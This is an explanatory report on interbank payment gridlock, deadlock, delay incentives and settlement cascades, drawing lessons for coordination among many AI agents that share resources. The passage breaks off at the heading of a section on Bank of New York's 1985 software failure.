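# What payment system gridlock teaches about coordination failure among many AI agents

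## How do banks pay each other, and what is gridlock?

Payment system gridlock occurs when payments between banks stop because each bank is waiting for another to pay first, even though all of them are solvent and willing to pay. Central banks have studied this problem for decades. AI agents that share resources can also block one another, and this report is about how much the banks' experience can teach us about such agents.

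An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps with little human direction. For instance, an agent asked to repair a program might read the code, edit a file, run the tests and edit again, without a person approving each step. When hundreds of agents work on the same files or share a computing budget, each agent's progress depends on what the others have finished or released. Banks have long depended on each other in a similar way.

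### Settlement, gross and net

When a customer wires money to someone at another bank, the sending bank owes the receiving bank that sum. The banks pay the debt through their settlement accounts, which they hold at the central bank. The payment settles when the central bank moves the sum from the sending bank's account to the receiving bank's. In the United States, most large payments of this kind go over Fedwire, a system the Federal Reserve runs.

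To settle a payment, a bank needs liquidity, which is money it can use at once. This consists of its central bank balance plus any credit it may draw during the day. How much it needs depends largely on the settlement method. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $50 and B owes A $40. Under netting, the banks offset the two payments and A sends only the $10 difference. Under gross settlement, both payments go through in full, one after the other, and the two banks need $50 between them whichever pays first.

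Netting needs less money, and for most of their history interbank payment systems used it, adding up the day's payments and settling the differences in the evening. *Gridlock Resolution in Interbank Payment Systems* (Bech and Soramäki, 2001) explains why central banks gave it up. In a netting system, a bank might credit its customer at noon with money that the sending bank would deliver only that night. If the sender failed in the afternoon, the receiver had already paid out money it would never get, and its own failure could bring down other banks. This risk grew as payment volumes rose steeply in the 1980s and 1990s, while better computers made real-time gross settlement (RTGS) practical. In RTGS, each payment settles individually, in full and with finality, as soon as the sender has the funds, so no bank has to rely overnight on a promise of payment.

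But RTGS also increased banks' need for liquidity. A central bank could lend its banks whatever they needed during the day, free and unsecured, but it would then bear the credit risk that RTGS had removed from the banks. Central banks therefore charge for this credit or require collateral, which gives banks a reason to use as little of it as they can.

*Gridlock Resolution in Payment Systems*, a shorter article also by Bech and Soramäki, uses several months of real payments from the Danish and Finnish systems in 1999 and 2000 to estimate how much liquidity the banks would have needed under each method. Settling every Danish payment immediately would have taken liquidity worth 37.2% of the day's payments on average, against 10.7% for netting at the end of the day. In Finland the figures were 27.4% and 4.3%. These estimates assume a fixed list of payments, but the banks had timed those payments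 to suit the liquidity they had and would probably have timed them differently under another system.

### How $15 billion paid $1.6 trillion

Banks can make a large volume of payments with a small stock of money. In August 2001, they sent more than $1.6 trillion over Fedwire on an average day, while their balances at the Federal Reserve came to about $15 billion, according to *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001* (McAndrews and Potter, 2002). McAndrews and Potter define turnover as the value of all payments made divided by the balances on deposit. That August it was above 100, so the average dollar changed hands more than a hundred times a day.

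To fund the rest of their payments, banks could borrow from one another in the federal funds market, but these loans only moved the $15 billion in central bank balances around. They could also borrow overnight from the Federal Reserve, but those loans averaged only $174 million. Overdrafts were larger. Banks could overdraw their accounts during the day, for a fee above a certain amount, and did so by $32.8 billion on average. Adding these overdrafts to the balances would bring turnover down to about 34, which is still a great deal of reuse. The remaining money came from other banks' payments. A bank that expected to receive $10 billion during the day could plan to send $10 billion without holding nearly that much in the morning. According to Bech and Soramäki, incoming payments covered about 70% of banks' total need for liquidity in TARGET, the network that then linked the national RTGS systems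 for euro payments.

This works well as long as the money keeps arriving. Each bank's plan for the day depends on the other banks' plans, which it can't see.

The 2001 figures no longer apply. Balances then earned no interest, so banks kept them as small as the rules allowed. Since then, balances have grown far faster than payments. In July 2025 FRFS, the Federal Reserve's payment services arm, put the average daily value on Fedwire at more than $4.7 trillion. The Federal Reserve's *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances of Depository Institutions* (2026) shows banks holding $3.06 trillion in the week to July 22, 2026, about $300 billion less than a year earlier. Dividing the 2025 daily payments by the 2025 balances gives a turnover of roughly 1.4. Together, American banks now start the day with most of the money they need for its payments, though any one of them can still run short.

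That abundance is a policy choice and may change. Derby (2026) reported in *NY Fed official plays down new FOMC language on ample reserves system* that the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee reaffirmed in June 2026 that it would keep reserves "ample", while its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, wants the central bank to hold fewer assets. The Federal Reserve creates most of these balances by buying assets, so a smaller portfolio would tend to bring back some of the old scarcity. In any case, the evidence from 2001 describes a system with very little slack, so the first question in applying it to another system is how much slack that system has.

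### One missing payment among three banks

McAndrews and Potter illustrate the danger with three banks that are not allowed to overdraw their accounts. Banks A and B start the day with $50 each, and Bank C starts with nothing. A owes B $50, B owes C $75, and C owes A $50.

On a normal day, A pays B $50 at ten in the morning, which leaves A with nothing and B with $100. At noon B pays C $75. C had no money before that, and at one o'clock it pays A $50. The day ends with $50 at A, $25 at B and $25 at C. The banks have made $175 of payments with balances of $100, so turnover is 175 / 100 = 1.75.

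Now suppose that B's computers fail after A has paid, so that B can receive money but cannot send it. Several banks were in this position after the attacks of September 11, 2001. B then holds all $100 in the system. C never gets its $75 and so cannot pay A, which ends the day with an empty account even though it made its payment. Only one payment has gone through, and turnover is 50 / 100 = 0.5.

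No bank has become poorer. C is still owed $75, A is still owed $50, and the $100 still exists, but the banks have lost the use of it. A second measure, the netting ratio, also shows this loss. It divides total payments by the amount that would have to move if the banks exchanged only the differences. On the normal day, B pays out $25 more than it receives and A pays out exactly what it receives, so a $25 transfer from B to C would replace all three payments, and the ratio is 175 / 25 = 7. On the bad day, no payment offsets any other, so the ratio is 1.

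C can solve its problem by borrowing. Only B has money to lend, and it may be able to make a loan even while it cannot process its customers' payments. If it can't, the central bank can lend instead. If the central bank lends C $50, C pays A, and total payments reach $100 on balances of $150, a turnover of about 0.67. The loan frees A's money, but the system now needs 50% more money to make fewer payments than before.

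### Gridlock and deadlock

In everyday speech, that was a gridlock. Bech and Soramäki use the word more narrowly, and their usage is helpful because it separates jams by what it takes to end them. They consider an RTGS system with a central queue, where payments wait when the sender lacks the funds. In a gridlock, no queued payment can settle alone, but some could settle if the central bank processed them together. In a deadlock, no group of queued payments can settle under the queue rules until somebody adds money or new payments.

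The shorter article illustrates both with one ring of payments in Danish kroner. A must pay B 15, B must pay C 20, and C must pay A 25. Only the opening balances differ between cases.

| State | Opening balances (A, B, C) | Payments one at a time | Balances if all three settle together (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | 15, 5, 10 | A can start, then B, then C | 25, 0, 5 |
| Gridlock | 10, 10, 10 | No bank can start | 20, 5, 5 |
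| Deadlock | 10, 0, 10 | No bank can start | 20, −5, 5 |

The top two rows contain the same amount of money, kr. 30. Moving kr. 5 from A to B stops all the payments, because A no longer has the kr. 15 it needs to begin. Every bank could still afford its payment if its incoming money arrived at the same time, so the central bank can end the gridlock by settling all three payments as a block. In the bottom row this doesn't work, because B would finish kr. 5 overdrawn. B needs another kr. 5 before the block can settle, and A would also need another kr. 5 if the payments had to settle one by one.

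The general definition runs along the same lines. Take any group *X* of queued payments. For each bank *i*, let *B<sub>i</sub>* be its balance including any credit line, *S<sub>i</sub>*(*X*) the total it would send if the group settled, and *R<sub>i</sub>*(*X*) the total it would receive. The group can settle if, for every bank,

*B<sub>i</sub>* − *S<sub>i</sub>*(*X*) + *R<sub>i</sub>*(*X*) ≥ 0,

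and if no payment in the group jumps ahead of one that its own bank placed earlier in the queue. A queue that contains at least one such group is in gridlock. A queue that contains none is in deadlock.

Because queued payments must be sent in order, a bank with kr. 10 whose first payment is for 15 and whose second is for 5 sends neither, although it could afford the second. The central bank could therefore resolve some deadlocks if it were free to reorder the queue. According to Bech and Soramäki, it usually is not, because banks are reluctant to let an outsider decide which of their payments goes first, and central banks want to avoid legal trouble if an urgent payment goes late.

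By these definitions, the jam that B's computers caused was a deadlock. B's $75 payment never reached a queue, and the only payment waiting was C's $50. C had no money, and rearranging the queue can't settle a single unfunded payment. Either a loan to C or the arrival of B's payment would have ended the jam, as the definition requires. A deadlock can therefore occur even when the system has plenty of money, if the money is in the wrong account.

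Gridlock is more common when liquidity is tight. When Bech and Soramäki cut the liquidity in their Danish simulation to the minimum needed for netting, the system spent more than 60% of the day in gridlock. The real Danish system had little gridlock. Banks there had large bond holdings they could pledge for credit, and close to 80% of payments had settled by noon on a normal day.

### The other meaning of deadlock

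Computer scientists use "deadlock" for a circular wait, in which each party holds something the next one needs and none lets go. For example, suppose two programs both need the same two files. If each program has locked one file and is waiting for the other file, they will wait forever unless something interrupts them. Two AI agents editing shared code can get stuck in the same way.

Confusingly, a circular wait is more like gridlock among banks than deadlock among banks. In both a circular wait and gridlock, the parties wait on one another in a ring, even though the system as a whole has everything it needs. But the remedies differ. Gridlocked payments can all go through simultaneously, because what each bank receives helps cover what it sends. Swapping files wouldn't help the two programs, because each needs both files together. One of them has to give up its file, and may lose work by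 doing so.

From here on, "deadlock" always means the payments kind, and "circular wait" means the computer science kind, even where researchers who study AI agents write "deadlock".

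## Why does a bank that could pay choose to wait?

In the three-bank example, payments stopped because B's computers failed. But a bank with working computers and access to credit may also hold back a payment, which leaves the banks expecting the money short in the same way. It waits because central bank credit is costly, while money arriving from other banks is free.

### Who bears the cost of a delay

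Suppose Banks A and B each owe the other $50 million, due today. If A pays first, it must find $50 million and do without it until B pays. If A lets B go first, it needs no money of its own, because it can pay B with what B has just sent. B must then find the $50 million instead, so A's delay does not reduce the total amount the two banks need.

When one party's choice imposes a cost on others, economists call that cost an externality. Angelini (1998) studied externalities among banks in *An analysis of competitive externalities in gross settlement systems*. According to the summary in *Delay by Contagion in Payment System* (2023), banks that must pay for credit during the day have an incentive to delay payments, and the outcome may not be the best for society.

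*Systemic Risk and Liquidity in Payment Systems* (Afonso and Shin, 2007) compares banks that delay payments to firms that save cash by paying their suppliers late. This can work for one firm but not for all of them at once, because each unpaid bill is money that another firm was counting on. The paper's example is the former Soviet Union after 1991, where unpaid bills built up among newly decentralized firms while output collapsed.

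### Morning or afternoon

*The intraday liquidity management game* (Bech and Garratt, 2003) models the problem as a game between two banks, and *Intraday Liquidity Management* (Bech, 2008) restates the game in a simple form. At dawn, each bank receives an order to pay $1 to a customer of the other. Both accounts are empty, so a bank that pays before it has received anything must borrow from the central bank. Each bank chooses whether to pay in the morning or the afternoon. Waiting until the afternoon costs it *D*, because the customer may demand compensation or take its business elsewhere. Waiting until the next day would cost so much that neither bank considers it.

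The cost of borrowing depends on the central bank's policy. Credit may be free, or it may require collateral, which costs the bank *C* for each half-day because it can't use those securities for anything else. Or the central bank may charge a fee *F* for each dollar overdrawn at noon or at the end of the day. The table gives the cost to A, then the cost to B.

| A pays in the | B pays in the | Free credit | Credit against collateral | Credit for a fee |
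|---|---|---|---|---|
| morning | morning | 0, 0 | *C*, *C* | 0, 0 |
| morning | afternoon | 0, *D* | 2*C*, *D* | *F*, *D* |
| afternoon | morning | *D*, 0 | *D*, 2*C* | *D*, *F* |
| afternoon | afternoon | *D*, *D* | *C* + *D*, *C* + *D* | *D*, *D* |

When credit is free, both banks pay in the morning, because waiting is costly and saves them nothing on borrowing. The first central banks to adopt RTGS lent for free, and according to Bech, the size of the resulting overdrafts surprised many of them.

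If credit costs less than delay, both banks also pay in the morning under the other two policies. The interesting case is the one where credit costs more. Bech illustrates the fee game with *F* = 5 cents and *D* = 2 cents. Setting *C* to 5 cents as well allows a direct comparison of what A would pay, in cents:

| Policy | A's choice | If B pays in the morning | If B waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Pay in the morning | 5 | 10 |
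| Collateral | Wait | 2 | 7 |
| Fee | Pay in the morning | 0 | 5 |
| Fee | Wait | 2 | 2 |

Under the collateral policy, A saves 3 cents by waiting, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both wait, at a cost of 7 cents each. If both had paid early, it would have cost them only 5 cents each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

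Under the fee policy, A does best by copying B. If B pays in the morning, paying then costs A 0 and waiting costs it 2. If B waits, waiting costs A 2 and paying in the morning costs it 5. Once both banks are paying early, or both are waiting, neither can lower its cost by changing alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any one of them can catch a hare alone.

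The timing of the cost explains the difference between the two policies. A bank must pledge collateral before it can pay, and it bears that cost even if the other bank's dollar arrives a minute later. The fee depends on the balance at noon, and by then two morning payments have cancelled out.

### When a promise is enough

In the prisoner's dilemma, assuring A that B will pay early doesn't help. A would still wait, and would pay 2 cents instead of 7. For A to pay early, credit has to become cheaper than delay. A central bank can accept more kinds of collateral, for instance, or use rules and fees to make lateness expensive. Bech cites evidence from Switzerland that cheaper liquidity speeds up payments. The Swiss central bank offered no credit during the day until autumn 1999. After it began to lend, the share of the day's payments that settled by noon rose from a third to a half.

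In the stag hunt, the banks can reach the better outcome with the costs as they are, provided that each expects the other to pay early. How confident must they be? Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B pays in the morning. Paying early then costs A (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and waiting costs *D*, so A pays early only if

*p* > 1 − *D*/*F*.

With a fee of 5 cents and a delay cost of 2 cents, A will pay early only if it is more than 60% sure that B will too. If A thinks the chance is only 50%, it waits, and a cautious bank may wait even when both banks would prefer to pay early. A fee of 3 cents would lower the 60% threshold to one third. Incentives therefore matter in the stag hunt too, because they determine how confident each bank must be in the other before it pays early.

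A central queue that offsets opposing payments can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In Bech's version, two payments submitted in the same morning cancel without any collateral, so the cost of both banks paying early falls from 5 cents to 0. A then prefers to pay early if B does. If B waits, A still prefers to wait, because waiting costs it 7 cents and paying early costs 10. Bech expects both banks to choose the morning, since that is better for both. But with these numbers, a bank that thinks the other is equally likely to pay early or wait would expect a cost of 5 cents from paying early and 4.5 from waiting, so it would wait. Even with offsetting, each bank must be confident enough that the other will pay early.

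### Doubt, repetition and more banks

So far, each bank has known that the other has a payment to send, but real banks often don't know this. Bech and Garratt also studied a game in which an order arrives at dawn only with some probability. Even if B always pays promptly when it has an order, A risks the 5-cent fee on mornings when B has none. If the chance of an order is below 60%, A does better to wait, and trust between the banks can't sustain early payment. Delay can even be cheaper for both banks if few orders arrive at dawn and many at noon, because more payments cancel out in the afternoon.

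Technical failures also give banks a reason to wait, but in the fee game they have to be very likely to prevent early payment. With the same costs, early payment remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither bank would gain by switching to late payment on its own, unless the chance that a bank's connection is down in the morning exceeds 40%.

Bech notes that little is known about what a delay costs a bank, so an outsider can't easily tell whether credit is cheaper than delay. American policy also no longer matches either column of the table. The Federal Reserve had charged for overdrafts since 1994, but in 2008 it proposed to make them free for banks that pledged collateral and more expensive for the rest.

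Banks also meet every business day, which should make cooperation easier. Suppose each bank pays early as long as the other does, and waits forever after the first lapse. Let *β* be the weight that a bank gives to tomorrow's costs relative to today's. In the collateral game, early payment becomes an equilibrium once

*β* > 1 − *D*/*C*,

which is 0.6 in the example. Above 0.75, a bank would choose this strategy even if it thought the odds were even that the other bank would always delay. For costs only a day apart, a bank's *β* should be very close to 1, so repetition ought to remove most of the dilemma.

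However, the threat works only if a bank can tell whether another bank is holding back payments or has none to make. *Payments, Reserves, and Financial Fragility* (Goldstein, Yang and Zeng, 2025) models this difficulty as a repeated game in which two agents pass a single unit of money back and forth. The agent holding the money learns privately whether it has a payment to make and decides whether to send it, and a technical fault may then stop the transfer. If no money arrives, the other agent can't be sure why. When being without the money for a while does little harm, the agents always pay, and when it does a lot of harm, they never do. In between, their decisions depend on what happened before, so earlier delays lead to later ones without any new shock. The paper finds the same result with more than two agents. Repeated dealings can therefore discipline banks, but they can also keep a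 slowdown going after its original cause has disappeared.

Bech finds similar results when the one-day game has three banks, each owing the other two $1. Delay still dominates under the collateral policy, and under the fee policy the banks can still all pay early or all wait. But the number of possible combinations of choices grows from 4 with two banks to 64 with three and 4,096 with four. Dividing the day more finely also makes coordination harder. If the banks can wait until the evening, the fee game gains another equilibrium, in which they all pay then. Banks may settle on a conventional time, such as the hour when payments to another settlement system are due.

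### How caution spreads

The fee game has what economists call strategic complementarity, meaning that each party gains more from acting when the others act too. The collateral game lacks it, since A saves the same 3 cents by waiting whether or not B pays early. In a larger system, complementarity also arises because a bank that receives less money has less to pay with.

In a simplified example, suppose a bank makes a $100 payment and each bank in turn passes on 80% of what it receives. The resulting payments of $100, $80, $64 and so on add up to $500. If every bank passes on only 20%, the total is $125, which is three quarters less.

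*Precautionary Demand and Liquidity in Payment Systems* (Afonso and Shin, 2008) simulates 50 banks modeled on the largest users of Fedwire. In normal conditions, a bank pays out up to 80% of its receipts and is willing to use half of its overdraft limit. Once it has used that half, it becomes cautious and pays out at most 20% of its receipts, plus a very small amount of credit each minute. It returns to normal when its balance is positive again. The two percentages come from estimates of how real banks behaved before and after the attacks of September 2001.

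They then made six banks cautious from the start of the day. At first the other 44 paid as usual and covered the missing receipts with overdrafts. Some of them reached half their limits and became cautious too, which reduced what the remaining banks received. Once enough banks had switched, payments froze, and many were still waiting when the system closed. Money piled up in the cautious banks' accounts, and their attempt to conserve liquidity sharply increased total borrowing from the central bank.

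When only one bank started out cautious, the damage was smaller, and when all 50 did, the market froze quickly. Payments were also left unsettled at the close when Afonso and Shin tried milder caution, with payout rates of 30%, 40% and 60%. Still, six banks out of 50 is more than a tiny disturbance, and the simulation follows one artificial day rather than an average over many. It also assumes the switch from 80% to 20% instead of deriving it from what the banks would gain.

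Unlike the bad outcome in the stag hunt, this freeze happens because banks run down their credit and switch rules. In their earlier paper, Afonso and Shin prove that if every bank pays out less than a dollar for each extra dollar it receives, and the banks' rules stay fixed, only one pattern of payments is consistent with those rules, so a change in expectations alone can't move the system from a good pattern to a bad one. A reassuring announcement may therefore do little for a bank that has already used half its credit limit, whereas more credit would help at once.

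### Waiting on ordinary days

These models come from a time when banks held little money at the central bank. In early 2020, large American banks still tended to send more after receiving more, even though American banks then held well over $1 trillion there. *How abundant are reserves?* (Afonso, Duffie and colleagues, 2022) used Fedwire records from the first 100 business days of that year to compare what each of the 15 largest banks sent each minute with what it had received in the previous 15 minutes. Receiving 1% more predicted sending about 0.4% more in the next minute, even after accounting for the bank's opening balance. The link also held outside periods of market stress.

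The size of the effect depends on the statistical method. A simpler regression gave an effect of 0.04%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The estimate rose to about 0.12% when Afonso and colleagues kept only the minutes in which a bank made payments. They consider the simpler regression poorly suited to the data because banks sent nothing in almost 45% of the minutes. Receipts and payments could also be linked for reasons other than banks choosing to wait, such as customers spending money as soon as they receive it. But the link was weaker when banks held larger balances, as one would expect if banks were timing payments to save liquidity.

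Payment delays can also warn of trouble. Copeland, Duffie and Yang (2025), in *Reserves Were Not So Ample After All*, studied the ten banks most active in the repo market, where financial firms borrow cash against securities, usually overnight. By early September 2019, total balances at the Federal Reserve had fallen to about $1.4 trillion, less than half of what banks held in July 2026. On September 17, the overnight repo rate jumped to 3.15 percentage points above the rate the Federal Reserve pays on balances. That day, the ten banks received the first half of their incoming payments 151 minutes later than average. In March 2020, when the pandemic set off another rush for cash, the delay reached 155 minutes.

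The delays had been growing well before the 2019 crunch. Copeland and colleagues found that by September 2019, the ten banks' incoming payments of $100 million or more were arriving about two and a half hours later in the day than in early 2017. The ten banks sent their own large payments at about the same time as before, and smaller payments showed no such gap. A general slowdown in computers or customer orders would be unlikely to produce that pattern. It fits better with other banks holding back the payments that used the most liquidity. *Why are central banks struggling to reduce their balance sheets?* (Duffie, 2025) reports that the next 90 largest banks paid the ten later on days when their own balances were lower, and that these balances accounted for 69% of the variation in timing.

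The average delay over the previous two weeks also helps to predict repo rates. According to Duffie, when this delay increases by one standard deviation, or roughly 47 minutes, the predicted gap between the repo rate and the rate on balances widens by 0.07 percentage points. The estimates by Copeland and colleagues imply about 0.04 points after controlling for the ten banks' own balances and several other influences. Scarce reserves could cause both the delays and the high rates, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other. But delays could plausibly worsen a shortage, because a dealer bank still waiting for its money has less to lend.

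## How does a local shortage become a system-wide jam?

Payments can also back up when no bank is deliberately delaying them. A bank that has run out of money can't pay its partners, some of them run out in turn, and soon banks far from the original shortage are waiting for payments too. *Congestion and Cascades in Payment Systems* (Beyeler, Glass and colleagues, 2006) simulates this mechanism in isolation. Each bank in the simulation pays whenever it has money instead of acting strategically, so any jam must come from how money moves through the system.

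### A system of willing payers

The main simulations have 200 banks and 580 links. Each bank pays only the banks it has links to, an average of 2.9. A few banks have many more partners than the rest, as on Fedwire. *New approaches for payment system simulation research* (Soramäki, Beyeler and colleagues, 2007) reports that Fedwire's payment network had more than 6,600 participants and 70,000 links, but 66 participants and 181 links accounted for 75% of the value transferred.

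Every payment in the model is one unit. Customers' orders arrive at random, and a bank gets on average one order per partner in each unit of time. It pays at once if it has money, and otherwise puts the order in its own queue and pays as soon as money arrives.

The total amount of money never changes. A bank with *k* partners starts with *l*√*k* units, where the liquidity factor *l* is the same for all banks. With *l* = 1, a bank with four partners starts with 2 units, and with *l* = 250 it starts with 500. In both cases it gets about four orders per unit of time.

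Each customer deposit has the same small chance of turning into a payment order. A bank that has received more than it was asked to pay gains deposits and so tends to get more orders, while a bank that has received less tends to get fewer. This feedback slowly pulls every bank back toward its starting position.

### From steady flow to bursts

When *l* is 250, the number of payments settled in a short period closely follows the number of new orders. Banks sometimes pay out more than they receive, but their balances cover the gap, and each bank can operate without regard to the others.

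When banks have less money, they temporarily run out and begin to queue orders. Suppose a bank that still has a unit of money receives an order to pay a bank with a queue. The second bank uses that unit to pay one of its own queued orders, the next bank does the same, and the chain continues until the unit reaches a bank with nothing queued. This chain is called a settlement cascade. In the model, a single payment can release hundreds of others. Quiet periods, when queues build up, alternate with bursts of settlement, and the number of payments in a given period becomes a poor indicator of how many orders have just come in.

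Between cascades, every queued payment is at a bank with no money. With so many waiting, some would surely offset each other if a central bank could process them together, so this is gridlock by Bech and Soramäki's definition. But the model has no central queue, so the banks have to wait for the next spare unit to arrive.

At the lowest liquidity level tested, about 2.7% of all deposits were stuck in queues. The system had 10,000 deposits per link, or 5.8 million in total, so roughly 157,000 payments were waiting. Fewer than 580 new orders arrived per unit of time, so the queues held more than 270 time units' worth of orders.

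The shift from smooth to congested operation is gradual. *The Payments System and the Market for Interbank Funds* (2007), a New York Fed summary of a conference session on this work, reports no abrupt transition. The cascades also have a typical size, whereas some well-known physical models produce avalanches of every size. Each step of a cascade removes one payment from a queue, so a cascade uses up the queued payments it needs to continue.

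### The average length of a cascade

A short calculation gives the average length. Let *P* be the chance that a new order reaches a bank with funds, and let *L* be the average number of queued payments that a cascade releases. With probability *P*, the bank pays at once and starts a cascade, so each new order releases *P* × *L* queued payments on average. With probability 1 − *P*, the order joins a queue. Once the queues have stopped growing, releases must balance additions:

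*P* × *L* = 1 − *P*, so *L* = 1/*P* − 1.

This average includes cascades of length zero, in which the first payment goes to a bank with no queue. The table shows the formula worked through for 100 new orders.

| *P* | Paid at once | Queued | Average releases per cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 80 | 80 / 20 = 4 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 95 | 95 / 5 = 19 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 98 | 98 / 2 = 49 |

The bottom row is close to a run with *l* = 1, where only about 2% of orders reached banks without queues.

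Following a single cascade gives the same answer. If every bank without funds has a queue, each payment has a 1 − *P* chance of reaching a bank that passes the money on. The chance that a cascade releases at least 50 payments is then (1 − *P*)<sup>50</sup>. This is about 1 in 70,000 when *P* is 0.2 and about 1 in 13 when *P* is 0.05, an increase of more than 5,000 times.

The simulated averages matched the formula closely, but individual cascades varied more than it predicts, with more short and more long ones. Beyeler and colleagues suspect that banks with money tend to be near one another in the network. A payment from such a bank often comes straight back to it, which ends the cascade early. A cascade that gets far from these banks is less likely than average to end at the next step. Cascades were shorter on average in a ring network with a few shortcuts. A network of 1,000 banks gave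 a distribution much like the original one.

The formula can't predict *P* from the amount of money in the system, so *P* has to come from the simulation. In the simulations, average cascade length was roughly proportional to *l* raised to the power −5/6 once *l* was below 100. At that rate, cutting the money to a tenth makes cascades nearly seven times as long.

### When does congestion start?

A bank's queue starts when its money runs out before anything replenishes it. Beyeler and colleagues therefore compare three characteristic times.

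The depletion time is how long a bank's opening balance can be expected to last. If payments in and out are random, a bank's balance will typically have moved by about √*n* units after *n* payments. A bank with *k* partners sends and receives a total of about 2*k* payments per unit of time. Its opening balance is *l*√*k*, so the typical movement equals that balance after *l*²/2 units of time.

The return time is how long a bank takes to get back to its starting position after drifting away. With 10,000 deposits per link, it is about 100 time units. The return time is longer with more deposits because they weaken the pull back toward the start.

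The redistribution time is how long lending between banks takes to even out their positions, so it matters only if banks can lend to each other. It equals 1/*c*, where *c* describes how easily money moves through the lending market.

Congestion should be rare if the depletion time is long compared with the return time, or if lending redistributes money before balances run out. With *c* = 0.01, the redistribution time is 100, so jams should appear only when the depletion time, *l*²/2, is below 100, or *l* is below about 14. The 2006 paper put the threshold for *l* at 100 because it used *l* as the depletion time. The journal version, *Congestion and cascades in payment systems* (Beyeler, Glass and colleagues, 2007), corrected the formula.

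However, the corrected formula is a poor guide to where congestion begins without lending. The simulation was still congested at *l* = 100, where the depletion time is 5,000, or fifty times the return time. The model's equation for banks' long-run drift gives a better comparison. It implies that a bank's net position has a standard deviation of 100√*k*, so an opening balance of *l*√*k* covers one standard deviation when *l* is 100 and two and a half when it is 250. With 1,000 deposits per link, the standard deviation is about 32√*k*, and congestion appeared between *l* = 50 and *l* = 25. In both versions, jams became noticeable at about the point where a bank's own money no longer covered an ordinary run of net outflows.

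### A little lending goes a long way

In the three-bank example, a loan to C would have restarted payments. Beyeler and colleagues added a market that makes such loans automatically. It subtracts each bank's opening balance and queue from its current balance, then compares the result with the average across participating banks. Money flows from banks above the average to banks below it, at a rate of *c* times the gap. Any bank can lend to any other, including banks it never pays.

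With *l* = 1, the number of queued payments fell by 49% when *c* was 0.0001 and by 95% when it was 0.01. The market also reduced the money banks needed to keep the average delay to one time unit. Without lending, they needed a liquidity factor of about 150. With *c* = 0.01, they needed a factor of 8, or about a nineteenth of the money.

The flow through the market was only about 0.1% to 2% of the flow of payments. This is probably because most payments offset each other over time, so lenders only have to correct the remaining imbalance. A bank with a queue also spends any unit it receives immediately, so one loaned unit may settle a long chain of other banks' payments.

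But the 2% is not an estimate of how much lending a real payment system needs, because this market has no interest rates, lenders don't worry about being repaid, and banks with a surplus never choose to keep it. Beyeler and colleagues cite an estimate that overnight lending on Fedwire was about 30% of payment value, though banks borrow for many reasons besides funding the day's payments.

If banks cut their balances because they can borrow in the interbank lending market, they will have too little money if that market fails. *The Payments System and the Market for Interbank Funds* warns that a disruption to lending would greatly increase congestion unless the central bank or someone else added liquidity.

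### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is foresight. Its banks never expect a shortage, so they never hoard money in advance, and the model can't produce the self-fulfilling freeze of the stag hunt. It is therefore useful for showing how much congestion arises without fear, but it probably understates how bad a real jam could get.

The model also has no urgent payments, no large payments that a small balance can't cover, no end-of-day settlement deadline, and no central bank that adds money when queues grow. Customers' orders are independent of one another, whereas a market panic would prompt many customers to pay at once.

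The same researchers later relaxed some of these assumptions. In a model that Soramäki and colleagues describe, banks learn from experience how much money to set aside each day. They set aside more when delays are expensive relative to liquidity, and do better than they would by delaying all payments or funding them all in advance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Understanding congestion and cascades in exchange systems* describes a model of two payment systems joined by foreign exchange trades. If each side of a trade settles only when the other does, neither party can pay and get nothing back. But payments in each system then also depend on liquidity in the other, so a shortage can spread between them.

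### Passing on work and passing on capacity

Beyeler and colleagues distinguish between systems that pass on work and systems that pass on capacity, a difference that matters a great deal for AI agents. In supply chains and computer networks, each party usually passes work to the next. A factory that ships parts faster gives the next factory more to process, and a computer that sends more data can overwhelm the one receiving it. Banks pass on capacity, because a bank that pays promptly gives the receiver money to make its own payments, which tends to shorten the receiver's queue.

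Slowing down the sender gives an overloaded factory time to catch up, but it delays money that a bank short of cash needs. Before applying a remedy from payment systems to AI agents, one has to know whether the agents are passing on work that adds to the receiver's load or resources that the receiver needs to act.

*DEALS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own queues of tasks and lets it pass tasks to its neighbors without a central controller. An agent scores each neighbor by adding the difference between their backlogs to a weighted difference between their past success rates on that type of task. It forwards the task to the neighbor with the best score if that score is high enough, and otherwise does the work itself. Forwarding shortens the sender's queue and lengthens the receiver's. When three agents built on different models routed tasks by backlog alone, they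 shared the work about evenly but solved only 44% of the problems on a mathematics test. Giving success rates a heavy weight raised this to 74%, but the strongest agent then produced about 99% of the final answers. Routing for quality can therefore concentrate the load on one agent, which would matter more if tasks arrived faster than that agent could finish them.

Agents can also add to the total workload. According to *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they generate further requests as they branch, retry and exchange information. In the payment model, congestion slightly reduces the number of new orders, because customers can't spend money that is stuck in a queue. Among agents, slow responses could instead trigger retries that make the congestion worse.

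When one agent pays another, the recipient can use that money to make its own payments. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that buy data, computation and other agents' services with money from their own wallets. An agent can spend only what its wallet holds, so if it needs a customer's payment to pay a supplier, a delay by the customer could also delay the payment to the supplier. Sharing funds helps, much as lending does among banks. In simulations of 1,000 agents, pooling funds and settling payments on the pool's own books required 52% to 77% less idle money than keeping separate wallets. The saving was smallest when many agents tended to need money at the same time.

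Chains of this kind may still be uncommon. On x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for individual requests, recipients rarely pay anyone onward, according to data that Xiang and colleagues cite. If the recipient doesn't pass the money on, a late payment can't set off a settlement cascade and does little harm beyond the agent that was owed it.

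## What happened when large banks could not send payments?

The models so far predict that trouble at one large bank can slow payments everywhere. Two failures at Bank of New York tested that prediction. In November 1985, a software fault stopped the bank from delivering securities, but this did little harm to other banks. In September 2001, the attacks on the World Trade Center cut communications at Bank of New York and several other banks, which disrupted payments for a week.

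### The software failure of 1985

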